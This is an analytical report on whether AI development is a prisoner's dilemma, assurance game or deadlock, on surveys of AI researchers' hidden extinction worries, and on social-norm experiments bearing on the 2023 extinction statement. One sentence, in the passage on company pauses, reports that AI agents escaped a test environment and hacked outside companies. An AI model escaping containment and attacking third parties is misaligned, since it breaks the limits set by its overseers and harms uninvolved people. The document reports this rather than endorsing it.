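Suppose that officials from many countries each have to decide how strictly to limit AI, from 0 to 100. A public report suggests 80, and one official's confidential briefing suggests 20. Both are equally precise, so her best guess at the right answer is 50. The other officials have read the same report but had different briefings. She guesses that their briefings average 50, which would make their estimates average 65 once they take the report into account. She also expects that they, on average, will think one another's estimates average 72.5, and each further step brings the figure closer to 80. Taking every step into account, she chooses 60. The effect does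 not require superhuman reasoning, because she would choose 57.5 even if she stopped after the first step.

The same thing happens with bad news about cooperation. Suppose a famous essay puts the chance that a treaty will hold at 20%, while a diplomat's private talks suggest 80%. If both sources are equally reliable, she should believe the chance is 50%. But if she cares as much about keeping in step with other diplomats as about being right, she will act as if it were 40%. In the formula, the weight on each source depends on its precision and on her wish to match others, not on whether the news is alarming, hopeful or gloomy. So if a public statement of alarm can move governments this way, an equally public and credible statement of despair can too.

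Morris and Shin call public information a "double-edged instrument". Errors in private briefings tend to cancel out across a large group, but an error in the public report pushes everyone the same way. When people care a lot about matching others, a somewhat better public report can even make their decisions worse. If r, the weight they put on matching others, is 0.75, this happens when private information is more than eight times as precise as the public report. The effect reverses if people do better by being different. For example, a company might gain by acting differently if its rivals' restraint left a gap in the market, and it would then lean more on its private information.

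### Which game are they playing?

Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the race to develop it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, and *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, both describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) rank the outcomes as in the assurance game, with 5 for mutual restraint and 3 for racing alone. They chose these numbers to express an argument about how dangerous racing is, and nobody has measured whether a government ranks the outcomes this way. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise concludes that adding shared existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

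*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how a state's choice to race or pause depends on how bad it thinks losing control of AI would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. It assumes that a winner who raced has a 15% risk of catastrophe. In one case, two evenly matched states compete in a winner-takes-all contest where a small lead counts for a lot. By the paper's formulas, both race if they think losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If they think it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these figures they are in an assurance game, where each does better to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race if it expects the other to race. If winning brings only 70% of the advantage it has in a winner-takes-all contest, this range runs from about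 0.8 to 5.9.

The result can be different in an uneven race. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both sides made the same choice. The leader can then accept the risk of pausing whatever the other side does. The state that is behind sees that pause as its only chance to overtake, and races unless losing control would be about 3.9 times as bad as winning is good. Assuring it that the leader sincerely intends to pause would not persuade it to pause too.

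Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible, because open letters, opinion polls and government summits since 2023 all point to growing fear of losing control. But the outcome of their game depends on how that fear compares with the value of winning, and governments may have come to value winning more over the same years. Their model also rules out deadlock. A mutual pause is always better than a mutual race, because two states that both pause are as likely to win as two that both race, and they lose nothing by waiting. A government that wants the economic or military benefits of AI this decade would not agree that it loses nothing by waiting. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

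In a 2026 online debate about a global pause, one commenter considered which of the three games each actor thinks it is in. The commenter guessed that employees of AI companies are divided among all three, that the companies see a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, and that the American government sees deadlock, though it has many competing voices, but had no idea about China. The commenter said a pause would be "trivial" if everyone saw an assurance game and knew that the others did too. If some saw a prisoner's dilemma, a pause would depend on whether a treaty could prevent secret cheating, and anyone who saw deadlock would need some other inducement to take part.

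The sorting is useful, but it is guesswork, as the commenter partly admits, and "trivial" is too strong. Two states can know that both would prefer mutual restraint and still race, because each doubts that the other will trust it enough to hold back first. Whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt may also depend on what restraint means. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, makes a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that builds alone can take what it wants from the other, but using them is closer to a stag hunt, since each side would rather not fire if the other doesn't. A company might therefore need only reassurance before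 it shares safety tests, but inspections and penalties before it halts a training run.

What governments and companies say about safety is poor evidence of which game they are in. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that every major player professes support for "responsible AI" while trying to take the lead. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that employees of several leading companies had signed a petition acknowledging that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Restraining alone is the worst outcome in all three games, so this acknowledgment does not show which one the companies are in. The employees also asked for an international way to slow development, which suggests that they are not in deadlock, though their employers may be.

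Conduct is more informative, particularly in situations where the three games predict different things:

| Situation | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has verifiably stopped | Stops too | Keeps going | Keeps going |
| A treaty with reliable inspections and penalties is on offer | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses, or wants something in return |
| A treaty without inspections is on offer | Accepts and complies if it trusts the rival | May sign, then cheats | Refuses, or signs and ignores it |

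For the United States and China, the best evidence would be internal assessments of what each would do if the other stopped. The next best would be offers to open their own largest data centres to inspectors. Refusing inspectors would not prove deadlock, because a state in an assurance game could also refuse in order to protect military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare, which found that states often refuse inspections for this reason. A better sign of deadlock would be a refusal even of inspections that reveal very little, such as counting large data centres from satellites. If one country visibly slowed its construction of such centres, whether the other slowed down or hurried to get ahead would also be evidence.

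Companies may offer more chances to observe this, because they sometimes stop for their own reasons. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. A rival that used such a pause to catch up would look like a player in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. Its lobbying could show which, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma gains from a rule that binds everyone, while a company in deadlock has reason to fight such a rule. A rival that also slowed down would look more like a player in an assurance game, unless it was only checking its own systems for the same fault.

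## Surveys and testimony on how much concern was hidden

The claim about the statement depends on people having hidden their worry and on others having misjudged it. A survey could test both by measuring three things in the same group: how worried people are in private, how worried they sound in public, and how worried they think the others are. No survey appears to have measured all three for extinction risk from AI. Several measured private worry and one measured guesses about colleagues, but the evidence that people kept quiet out of fear is mostly testimony.

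### Researchers' private estimates

The largest set of private estimates dates from October 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. AI Impacts, the research group in Berkeley that ran the survey, reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

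| Estimated probability of that outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| From human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| From future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

The exact figures deserve little trust. The median estimate was higher for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the second includes the first. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one researcher, Dietterich, who doubts that most respondents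 perform "a careful risk analysis". That is a serious objection to using the surveys to estimate the risk, but it matters less for studying hidden concern, because people can hide a worry they have not thought through.

Another researcher, Mitchell, ignored the invitation and suspects that those who accept are disproportionately junior or keen to be heard. If everyone who did not reply thought the risk was negligible, only 6% to 8% of the researchers contacted would put it at 10% or more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think the true share is much higher. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk estimate, 5%, as everyone else.

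An anonymous answer of 10% shows what a researcher thinks in private, but not that the researcher was hiding it. The same person might say 10% to anyone who asked, or might never have considered the question before the survey. The overall results were also public. AI Impacts had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022, and the first was among the most discussed scientific papers of 2017. In 2022, before the statement, the medians on the first two questions in the table were already 5% and 10%, though only 149 and 162 people answered them. This suggests that the concern existed before the statement and that the statement did little to increase it among researchers. A researcher who wanted to know what the field thought could have looked up the results, but would not have learned from them which colleagues had seen them too.

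### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 answers are still the standard comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), published in November, used them as its human benchmark for estimates from 241 AI models. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in late 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon".

In a newer survey, University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% of the answers named existential risk and 4% named the alignment or control of AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, and 5% named "hype", more than either. Since the question asked only for the greatest worry, someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10% could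 still have answered "misinformation". But if many researchers had been privately preoccupied with extinction and afraid to say so, a confidential open question gave them a good opportunity to mention it, and few did. AI Impacts puts the response rate at only 4%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a panel study of 272 experts from late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. A financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so the result has little bearing on extinction.

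*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the surveyed experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Their silence reflected a lack of concern rather than concealment, though some might become worried if they read more.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, report the one survey that asked AI researchers to guess each other's views on catastrophe. They ran it in May and June 2022 among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that developed the methods behind chatbots. Respondents marked whether they agreed with a statement and then guessed what share of the field would agree. The results cover 327 people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible:

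| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding artificial general intelligence and its risks should be a significant priority for the field | 58% | 56% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Governments should regulate NLP | 41% | 35% |
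| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

The method can detect a hidden opinion. Respondents underestimated by 19 points how many colleagues thought most of the field's research was dubious, and Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be keeping this view to themselves. On catastrophe there was almost no gap, and if anything respondents guessed a little high. Their average guess was 37%, but it would have been 30% if everyone had correctly chosen the 20–40% range, because each of the five ranges on offer was counted as its midpoint.

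An average can be accurate even when many of the individual guesses are wrong. Across all the statements, individual guesses were typically off by around 20 points, partly because the ranges were so wide. On regulation, the average guess was close, but 31% of respondents thought that no more than a fifth of the field would agree. People with no idea also tend to pick the middle of the scale, which would raise the average for a minority view and could offset underestimates by others. A list of names might therefore have been longer than some researchers expected and shorter than others did.

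The wording is also ambiguous, since "plausible" might mean a 1% chance or merely "not impossible", as a reader pointed out under *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by one of the organisers. A catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war also need not kill everyone. The sample leaned heavily towards academics, Americans and Twitter users. Still, the answers do not fit Dan Hendrycks's remark in 2023 that people in the field believed there were only "a handful of doomers". A year earlier, the average respondent had guessed that more than a third of colleagues thought a catastrophe on that scale was plausible.

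Another reader of the forum post had expected fewer NLP researchers to take such risks seriously. This is only one comment, but it comes from a forum where people often discuss AI risk, and it suggests that outsiders may have misjudged NLP researchers more than the researchers misjudged each other.

The survey counts against pluralistic ignorance among these researchers, but not against the fear of speaking first, which Cashman treats as a separate problem.

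### Testimony of a taboo

The clearest testimony about fear comes from David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was "a taboo topic", and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". In his view, this had set back public discussion by years.

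Krueger was in a good position to observe this, because he entered the field after 2012 already worried about the risk and asked experts about it. He is also an interested witness, since he says he initiated the 2023 statement and wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. His opening remarks to the committee did not name anyone whose career had suffered. He himself talked about the risk for over a decade, "every chance I get", and still became a professor. But testimony from professors leaves out people who left the field or never got a post.

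The same testimony also suggests that many researchers had not thought about the risk, and so had no belief to falsify. Krueger had hoped to find that the experts had good reasons not to be concerned, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it". Both explanations can be true, because a young researcher has little reason to think hard about a subject that might harm their career. But a letter would then work by making the subject respectable enough to think about, and concern would follow later. Krueger also says he saw more researchers become concerned over time, which describes people changing their minds as well as revealing what they already thought.

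Other researchers said openly that the danger was negligible. The bibliography of *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) includes a 2016 talk by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni called "Artificial Intelligence will empower us, not exterminate us". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists an estimate of less than 0.01% from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Their openness is weak evidence about whether a taboo kept worried researchers quiet, since skeptics would speak freely with or without one. Private answers are more useful, and in the 2023 survey 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, below 5%. Many of the researchers who never mentioned extinction were probably quiet because they were not very worried about it.

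Some people who were worried also spoke openly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. By 2026 some public estimates were much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Any taboo there had been no longer kept such people quiet, but the openness of famous researchers and those willing to be quoted is weak evidence of how freely a junior colleague can speak.

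### Politicians and the public

The surveys of politicians cover their own opinions, so they don't show whether politicians underestimate how worried their colleagues are. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so a real change of opinion is the obvious explanation. About half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which is a reason other than fear to stay silent.

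The best direct measurement of how the general public misjudges others' opinions of AI contradicts the usual account, in which people underestimate concern. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, reports a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 261, 247 and 253. Participants consistently underestimated how positive other people's attitudes to AI were, and this made them less willing to adopt it themselves. The effects were of medium size, and came partly through how risky participants thought AI was and whether they expected using it to do any good.

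The statement claim depends on people making the opposite mistake and underestimating how worried others are. If the public makes the same mistake about extinction that these participants made about AI in general, it already overestimates how many people are afraid, and a prominent letter of alarm could make the mistake worse. The study does not establish that, because it concerns attitudes towards using AI, and someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear more advanced systems. It does support one step of the argument, that beliefs about other people's attitudes affect what a person intends to do. But it also shows that nobody can assume which way those beliefs are wrong.

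The direction of the error may depend on who is guessing about whom. Lovich, Meier and Taylor (2025), in *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong*, report that 76% of executives believed their employees were enthusiastic about AI, while only 31% of non-managerial employees agreed. Employees have reasons to hide their dread of a new tool from their managers, so this gap is closer to what Kuran's theory predicts, although their anxiety was about their jobs rather than extinction.

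Anecdotal evidence also suggests that the public underestimates how worried AI researchers are. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* describes reactions to a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many readers refused to believe the claim, and some took it for a publicity campaign. Goedecke replies that such people have set out their fears in print since the 2000s. If so, the belief was public all along, and outsiders either had not noticed it or did not think it was sincere. Goedecke uses "AI researcher" to mean someone who thinks AI might kill everyone, so the post is poor evidence of how common the belief is.

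### Which groups have a gap

The evidence for hidden concern, and for mistaken guesses about it, differs by group:

| Group | Do members hide their concern? | Do others underestimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | Anecdotal evidence, mainly from Krueger | Colleagues: measured in 2022, almost no gap on average. Outsiders: anecdotal evidence |
| Company staff | Anecdotal evidence, including anonymous signatures on public appeals | No measurement |
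| Politicians | Anecdotal evidence from private remarks | No measurement |
| General public | No evidence of hiding | Measured only for attitudes to AI in general, where people overestimate negativity |

The evidence is thinnest for company staff and politicians, the two groups whose behaviour matters most to the claim about the statement. Only 22% of the NLP respondents, about 70 people, worked in industry, and most of them probably did not work at the companies building the most powerful systems. A better survey would ask staff at those companies for their own estimate of extinction risk, their guess at their colleagues' median estimate, and whether they had ever given their own estimate at work under their own name. Survey researchers already ask people to guess others' views when studying support for climate policy.

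On present evidence, legislators and newspaper readers could probably learn more about researchers from the 2023 statement than researchers could learn about each other.

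## Experiments on speaking up after learning what others think

People who learn that others share their view may still keep it to themselves. Psychologists and economists have tested this by measuring a group's views, telling some members the result, and comparing what those members do next with what the others do. The main experiments dealt with student drinking, women's jobs in Saudi Arabia, immigration to the United States and an imaginary hot dog business.

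### Drinking at Princeton

In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published a study of how Princeton students felt about drinking on campus. Students from all four years rated their own comfort with it and guessed how comfortable others were. They rated themselves less comfortable than their own friends and less comfortable than the average student, which cannot be true of a whole student body. They also thought opinion was more uniform than it was.

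Male students gradually shifted their own attitudes towards the one they wrongly thought everyone else held. If researchers do the same, someone who hides a worry about AI for years because colleagues seem calm may become less worried, and a letter could come too late to reveal that worry.

In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) tried to correct the mistake that Prentice and Miller had only measured. They held group discussions with 452 new Princeton students. In about half of the groups, an older student explained that students overestimate each other's comfort with drinking, and the group talked about why. The other groups discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, 143 of the students answered a questionnaire. Those who had heard about the misperception reported 3.1 drinks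 a week, compared with 5.1 for the rest.

The difference is large, but the evidence for it is weak. If the two kinds of discussion had the same effect, chance would still produce a gap this big about one time in twenty. The true uncertainty is greater, because students who live together often drink together, and the researchers assigned whole residential groups to a discussion but analysed the students as if each had been assigned separately. The study also had no group without a discussion, because university officials objected to including such a group, so nobody knows how much these students would have drunk without a discussion.

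By the follow-up, students in both kinds of group estimated the average student's comfort with drinking more accurately, and the lesson about misperception had no detectable effect on their estimates. Yet the students who heard the lesson drank less. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that it weakened the pressure to drink by showing that support for drinking was not unanimous. If so, an open letter could embolden a worried researcher by showing that respected colleagues dissent, even if it didn't change the researcher's estimate of how many do.

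### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) ran a stronger test in Riyadh in October 2017, reported in *Misperceived Social Norms*. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35, whose wives by custom usually need their agreement to take a job. Each session had 30 men from the same area, who on average knew half of the others in the room. Answering anonymously on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They guessed, on average, that 63% of the others would agree. Although the closest guess won a prize, 72% of the men guessed too low.

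The men might have been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. To check, the team used a list experiment in a national survey of about 1,500 married men. Half saw three statements about the labour market, and the other half saw the same three plus the one about women. Each man reported only how many statements he agreed with, so nobody revealed his opinion on any one. From the difference between the two groups' averages, the team estimated that 80% supported women working, almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked directly. The same method could measure hidden worry at an AI company without asking any employee to admit to it.

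In Riyadh, the researchers then showed a random half of the men how many in their session had agreed. Each man could take a $5 gift card or sign his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who saw the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who didn't. Larger corrections had larger effects. Among men who had overestimated support, the correction made no clear difference (28% signed up with it and 31% without it).

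Three to five months later, the survey company telephoned the men again, and the researchers could match 381 of them to their earlier answers:

| What husbands reported | Not informed (190 men) | Informed (191 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |
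| Average guess at neighbours' support for women working | 44% | 57% |

The corrected belief lasted for months, and many more wives looked for work. But the interview figures are small, at 2 women in one group and 11 in the other. The difference in employment could easily be chance, since the data fit anything from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 8. This weakest result is also the most relevant to open letters, because signing one is a visible act and employment is the outcome that neighbours can most easily see, whereas a job application is fairly private. Still, a few months is a short time to find a job, and getting one also depended on employers.

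The team later tested a more visible choice. A survey company offered 291 women a day's work as interviewers, either by phone from home or in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told a random half of them that 82% of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home. Of the women who were told this, 33% chose the malls and 27% turned up, according to company records, compared with 18% and 15% of the others. So correcting people's beliefs about what others think can change what they do in public, at least for one day's work.

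The experiment with the husbands is better evidence for the effect of correcting mistaken beliefs about others than for the effect of common knowledge. The charts appeared on individual phones, and half of the men in each room never saw them. The informed men were in the same position as Ana after her departing colleague took her aside. Learning privately what others thought was enough to change what some of them did, probably because they had feared their neighbours' disapproval. If worried researchers or legislators have the same fear, a trustworthy private survey might help them as much as a public letter.

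*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* repeated part of the survey with male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh and did not test the correction again. It found largely the same underestimation of support for women working, but markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. This suggests that a group can misjudge how common one opinion is but not how common a closely related one is. AI researchers might therefore misjudge how many colleagues fear extinction but not how many want a ban, or the reverse.

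### An anti-immigrant view becomes easier to express

The Saudi men were less alone than they thought, which most readers will welcome. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) found the same kind of effect with a view that many people would prefer went unsaid.

In 2018, researchers offered 1,600 people in and around Pittsburgh an extra dollar for letting the researchers donate to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, a group that wants much less immigration. The description of the group quoted its founder, who wrote that European-American society needs "a European-American majority" to persist. The researchers promised half the participants that they would publish only percentages. They led the others to think their names might appear beside their decisions on a website for local participants.

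The researchers also took advantage of a quirk of the 2016 presidential election. Hillary Clinton won the county that contains Pittsburgh, while Donald Trump won the wider metropolitan area. Each participant read one of these two facts, chosen at random, among other local facts:

| What participants read | Allowed the donation in private | Allowed the donation in public |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
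| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

In private, the election result made no difference to donations, so reading about Trump's win did not make people more hostile to immigration. In public, about a third of the potential donors held back if they had read about Clinton's win, but those who had read about Trump's did not. Those who had read about Trump's win also gave a higher estimate of how many local voters shared the founder's view, 50% compared with 43%, but they gave it after deciding whether to donate, which might have influenced it.

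These results alone do not show whether Trump's win removed a stigma or Clinton's created one. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2017) reports an earlier experiment suggesting that Trump's win removed one. Around the November 2016 election, participants were less willing to allow the donation if they expected a surveyor to see their choice. This gap disappeared among people who had learned of Trump's growing popularity before the vote. It also disappeared after he won.

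In a further experiment on how observers react, Bursztyn and colleagues asked 1,830 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had allowed the donation. They gave about 80 cents on average, but 88 cents if the person had allowed it publicly in an area that Trump won. In that case 8% gave nothing, compared with around 20% in the other cases. The researchers explain this with a model in which people care about the approval of those watching. Where a view is popular, some people express it only to fit in, so expressing it reveals less about what they think. Likewise, signing an open letter on AI risk would reveal less about the signer's views if worrying about AI became respectable.

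The model is symmetric between the two opinions, A and B. Learning that a view is popular makes it easier to express, whether the view is kind or cruel, right or wrong. If a public event revealed that many researchers privately find talk of extinction silly, it would become easier to mock the subject.

### A messenger or a loudspeaker

To test whether common knowledge adds anything to mutual knowledge, an experiment must hold the news constant and vary only who knows that others have heard it. Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker did this in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014). Participants imagined being a baker who could work alone for a certain profit, or earn more by making hot dog buns if the butcher made hot dogs that day. The butcher would make hot dogs only if their price was high enough, so the baker and butcher faced an assurance game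 on days when the price was high.

As the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes it, participants learned the price in one of four ways:

- With private knowledge, a messenger told the baker the price but had not told the butcher.
- In one version of shared knowledge, the messenger had told both of them, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew.
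- In the other version, the butcher knew that the baker would hear the price, but not that the baker would learn that the butcher had heard it too.
- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

About 10% of participants with private knowledge tried to cooperate, compared with just under half of those with either kind of shared knowledge, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Cooperation was highest after the loudspeaker announcement, which created common knowledge. This supports the organisers of the 2023 statement on extinction risk. But shared knowledge alone also made a large difference, so a widely read survey might achieve much of what a public statement can.

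The bakers faced an easier problem than a worried researcher does. They knew what each choice was worth, they and the butcher wanted the same outcome, and no employer could punish them for their choice. The experiment shows that people take account of who knows what when the only risk is that a partner won't cooperate.

It does not establish why the loudspeaker works. People might reason that others have heard it and know that everyone else has, or a public announcement might trigger an urge to act together. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) compare the second possibility with corals that release eggs and sperm at the full moon without reasoning about each other. To test whether people do reason about who knows what, they showed 57 participants cartoons of two security guards who witness a coffee spill.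 They then asked whether one guard would be justified in holding a belief about the other's beliefs that was nested 18 layers deep, stated in a sentence too long for anyone to follow. 89.5% of participants said yes when the guards had watched the spill in full view of each other, compared with 17.5% when each had seen it while hidden from the other.

The second figure should have been zero. Participants sometimes assumed that guards who had each learned something separately also knew that the others knew it, and two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study. A campaigner who sees an open letter everywhere for a week could just as easily assume that every legislator has seen it and knows that the others have too. The study's two experiments had only 117 participants in total and asked for judgements about fictional characters. They do not show what people would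 risk based on those judgements.

### From a survey result to a list of names

The Saudi husbands learned what share of a defined group agreed, from a survey they had just taken themselves. An open letter names the people who agreed to sign it, but the list of names doesn't show how many were asked. A letter with 300 signatures from researchers could mean that the organisers approached 350 and the great majority signed, or that they approached 10,000 and almost everyone declined or ignored them.

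A letter might have an effect even if it doesn't show what share of people agree with it. The two facts about the 2016 election in Pittsburgh were true, described roughly the same place and gave no percentages, yet they led people to different conclusions about their neighbours and to different behaviour. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to move opinion with a list of names, but worrying because the resulting opinion may be inaccurate. The Saudi researchers replaced a wrong number with a right one, whereas a letter can replace an underestimate with an overestimate.

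The effect of learning what others think also depends on how wrong people were beforehand. The Saudi men underestimated support by 24 points on average. The NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 made almost no error, on average, about their colleagues' views on an AI catastrophe. If other researchers are about as accurate, the Saudi results give no reason to expect a letter to change much among them.

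In Riyadh, the men whose disapproval a husband feared were largely the same men whose opinions appeared in the chart, so learning their opinions removed much of his reason for fear. An AI company employee may be more afraid of a manager, and a list of worried professors doesn't show how the manager would react. A chief executive's signature partly does, so for employees of the companies whose heads signed the 2023 statement, that signature may have mattered more than those of all the academics on the list.

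Participants in the experiments also risked much less than a researcher who signs a letter criticising an employer, who could lose a salary, a visa or a career. The husbands gave up a $5 gift card, and the women in the recruitment experiment committed themselves to a day in a shopping mall. Bursztyn and colleagues found that people in Pittsburgh became willing to be seen supporting an unpopular cause, but they faced only the mild threat of a hint that neighbours might see their names. The experiments do not show whether correcting people's beliefs about what others think would also lead them to speak up when they risk much more.

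Experts' names on a letter can also change readers' own opinions. The Pittsburgh researchers could rule out persuasion because private donations did not change. The Riyadh researchers did not ask the men again for their own opinions after the correction, but 87% already supported women working, so few were left to persuade. A letter about extinction could persuade a much larger share of its readers, because many of them have no firm opinion.

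Simulating researchers with chatbots will not settle the question. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 12 classic studies of human behaviour with ten AI models as the participants and found only limited and inconsistent agreement with the human results. Results can also vary greatly with the choice of model. In the simulation by YS, the lone objector's success rate ranged from 0% to 48% depending on the model.

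A direct test would need real researchers. Organisers could survey a large AI conference anonymously and then randomly divide the respondents into three groups. One would receive the percentage who are worried, another would receive a list of worried colleagues who had agreed to be named, and the third would receive nothing. Within each of the first two groups, half would get the information by private email and the other half would hear it together in a room. Everyone could then sign a statement, anonymously or by name. If the information raised anonymous and named signatures equally, it would probably have worked by persuasion. If it raised only named signatures, people had been hiding a view they already held. Any extra named signatures from those who heard the information together would show the added effect of common knowledge.

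## The May 2023 statement on extinction risk

There is a good record of who signed the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023, and of what politicians in Washington, London and Brussels said about extinction that year. This is enough to test whether official language changed. Separating the statement's effect from that of other events that spring is harder. Nobody ran a randomised trial or surveyed the same researchers and officials before and after the statement was published.

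### How the organisers gathered the names

Krueger told the Canadian parliamentary committee that he initiated the statement. He was then an assistant professor at Cambridge, according to the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories. That April, Krueger (2023) had asked in *Facing AI extinction* why more experts weren't "weighing in" on the danger. The center hosted the text and verified signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

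The organisers first showed the sentence to a few famous researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then reached several of the leading AI companies, where some employees signed it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, The New York Times). More than 350 people had signed when the center published the list. This is close to the approach that follows from Kuran's model, since famous and well-protected people went first and the others did not have to take a public position alone. There is no sign that the organisers promised to destroy the list if too few people signed, as they would have under Cashman's stricter scheme.

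Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the statement. So did Yoshua Bengio, Microsoft's chief technology officer, professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. The Center for AI Safety's website also lists Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did Meta's other leaders.

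Soon after the launch, a reader of the forum post announcing the statement complained that newly submitted signatures were not appearing on the list. The reader pointed out that many academics would find it more useful to know who had signed at their own university than to know that Hinton had. The Riyadh experiment, in which husbands learned the views of men from their own area, suggests that leaving out these names mattered. A junior researcher depends on the opinion of people in the same department, most of whom were not on the first list.

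Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the organisers kept the text short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or remedies. The organisers did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. Hendrycks also called the letter a "coming-out" for some industry leaders, and said that many people in the field "privately would express concerns".

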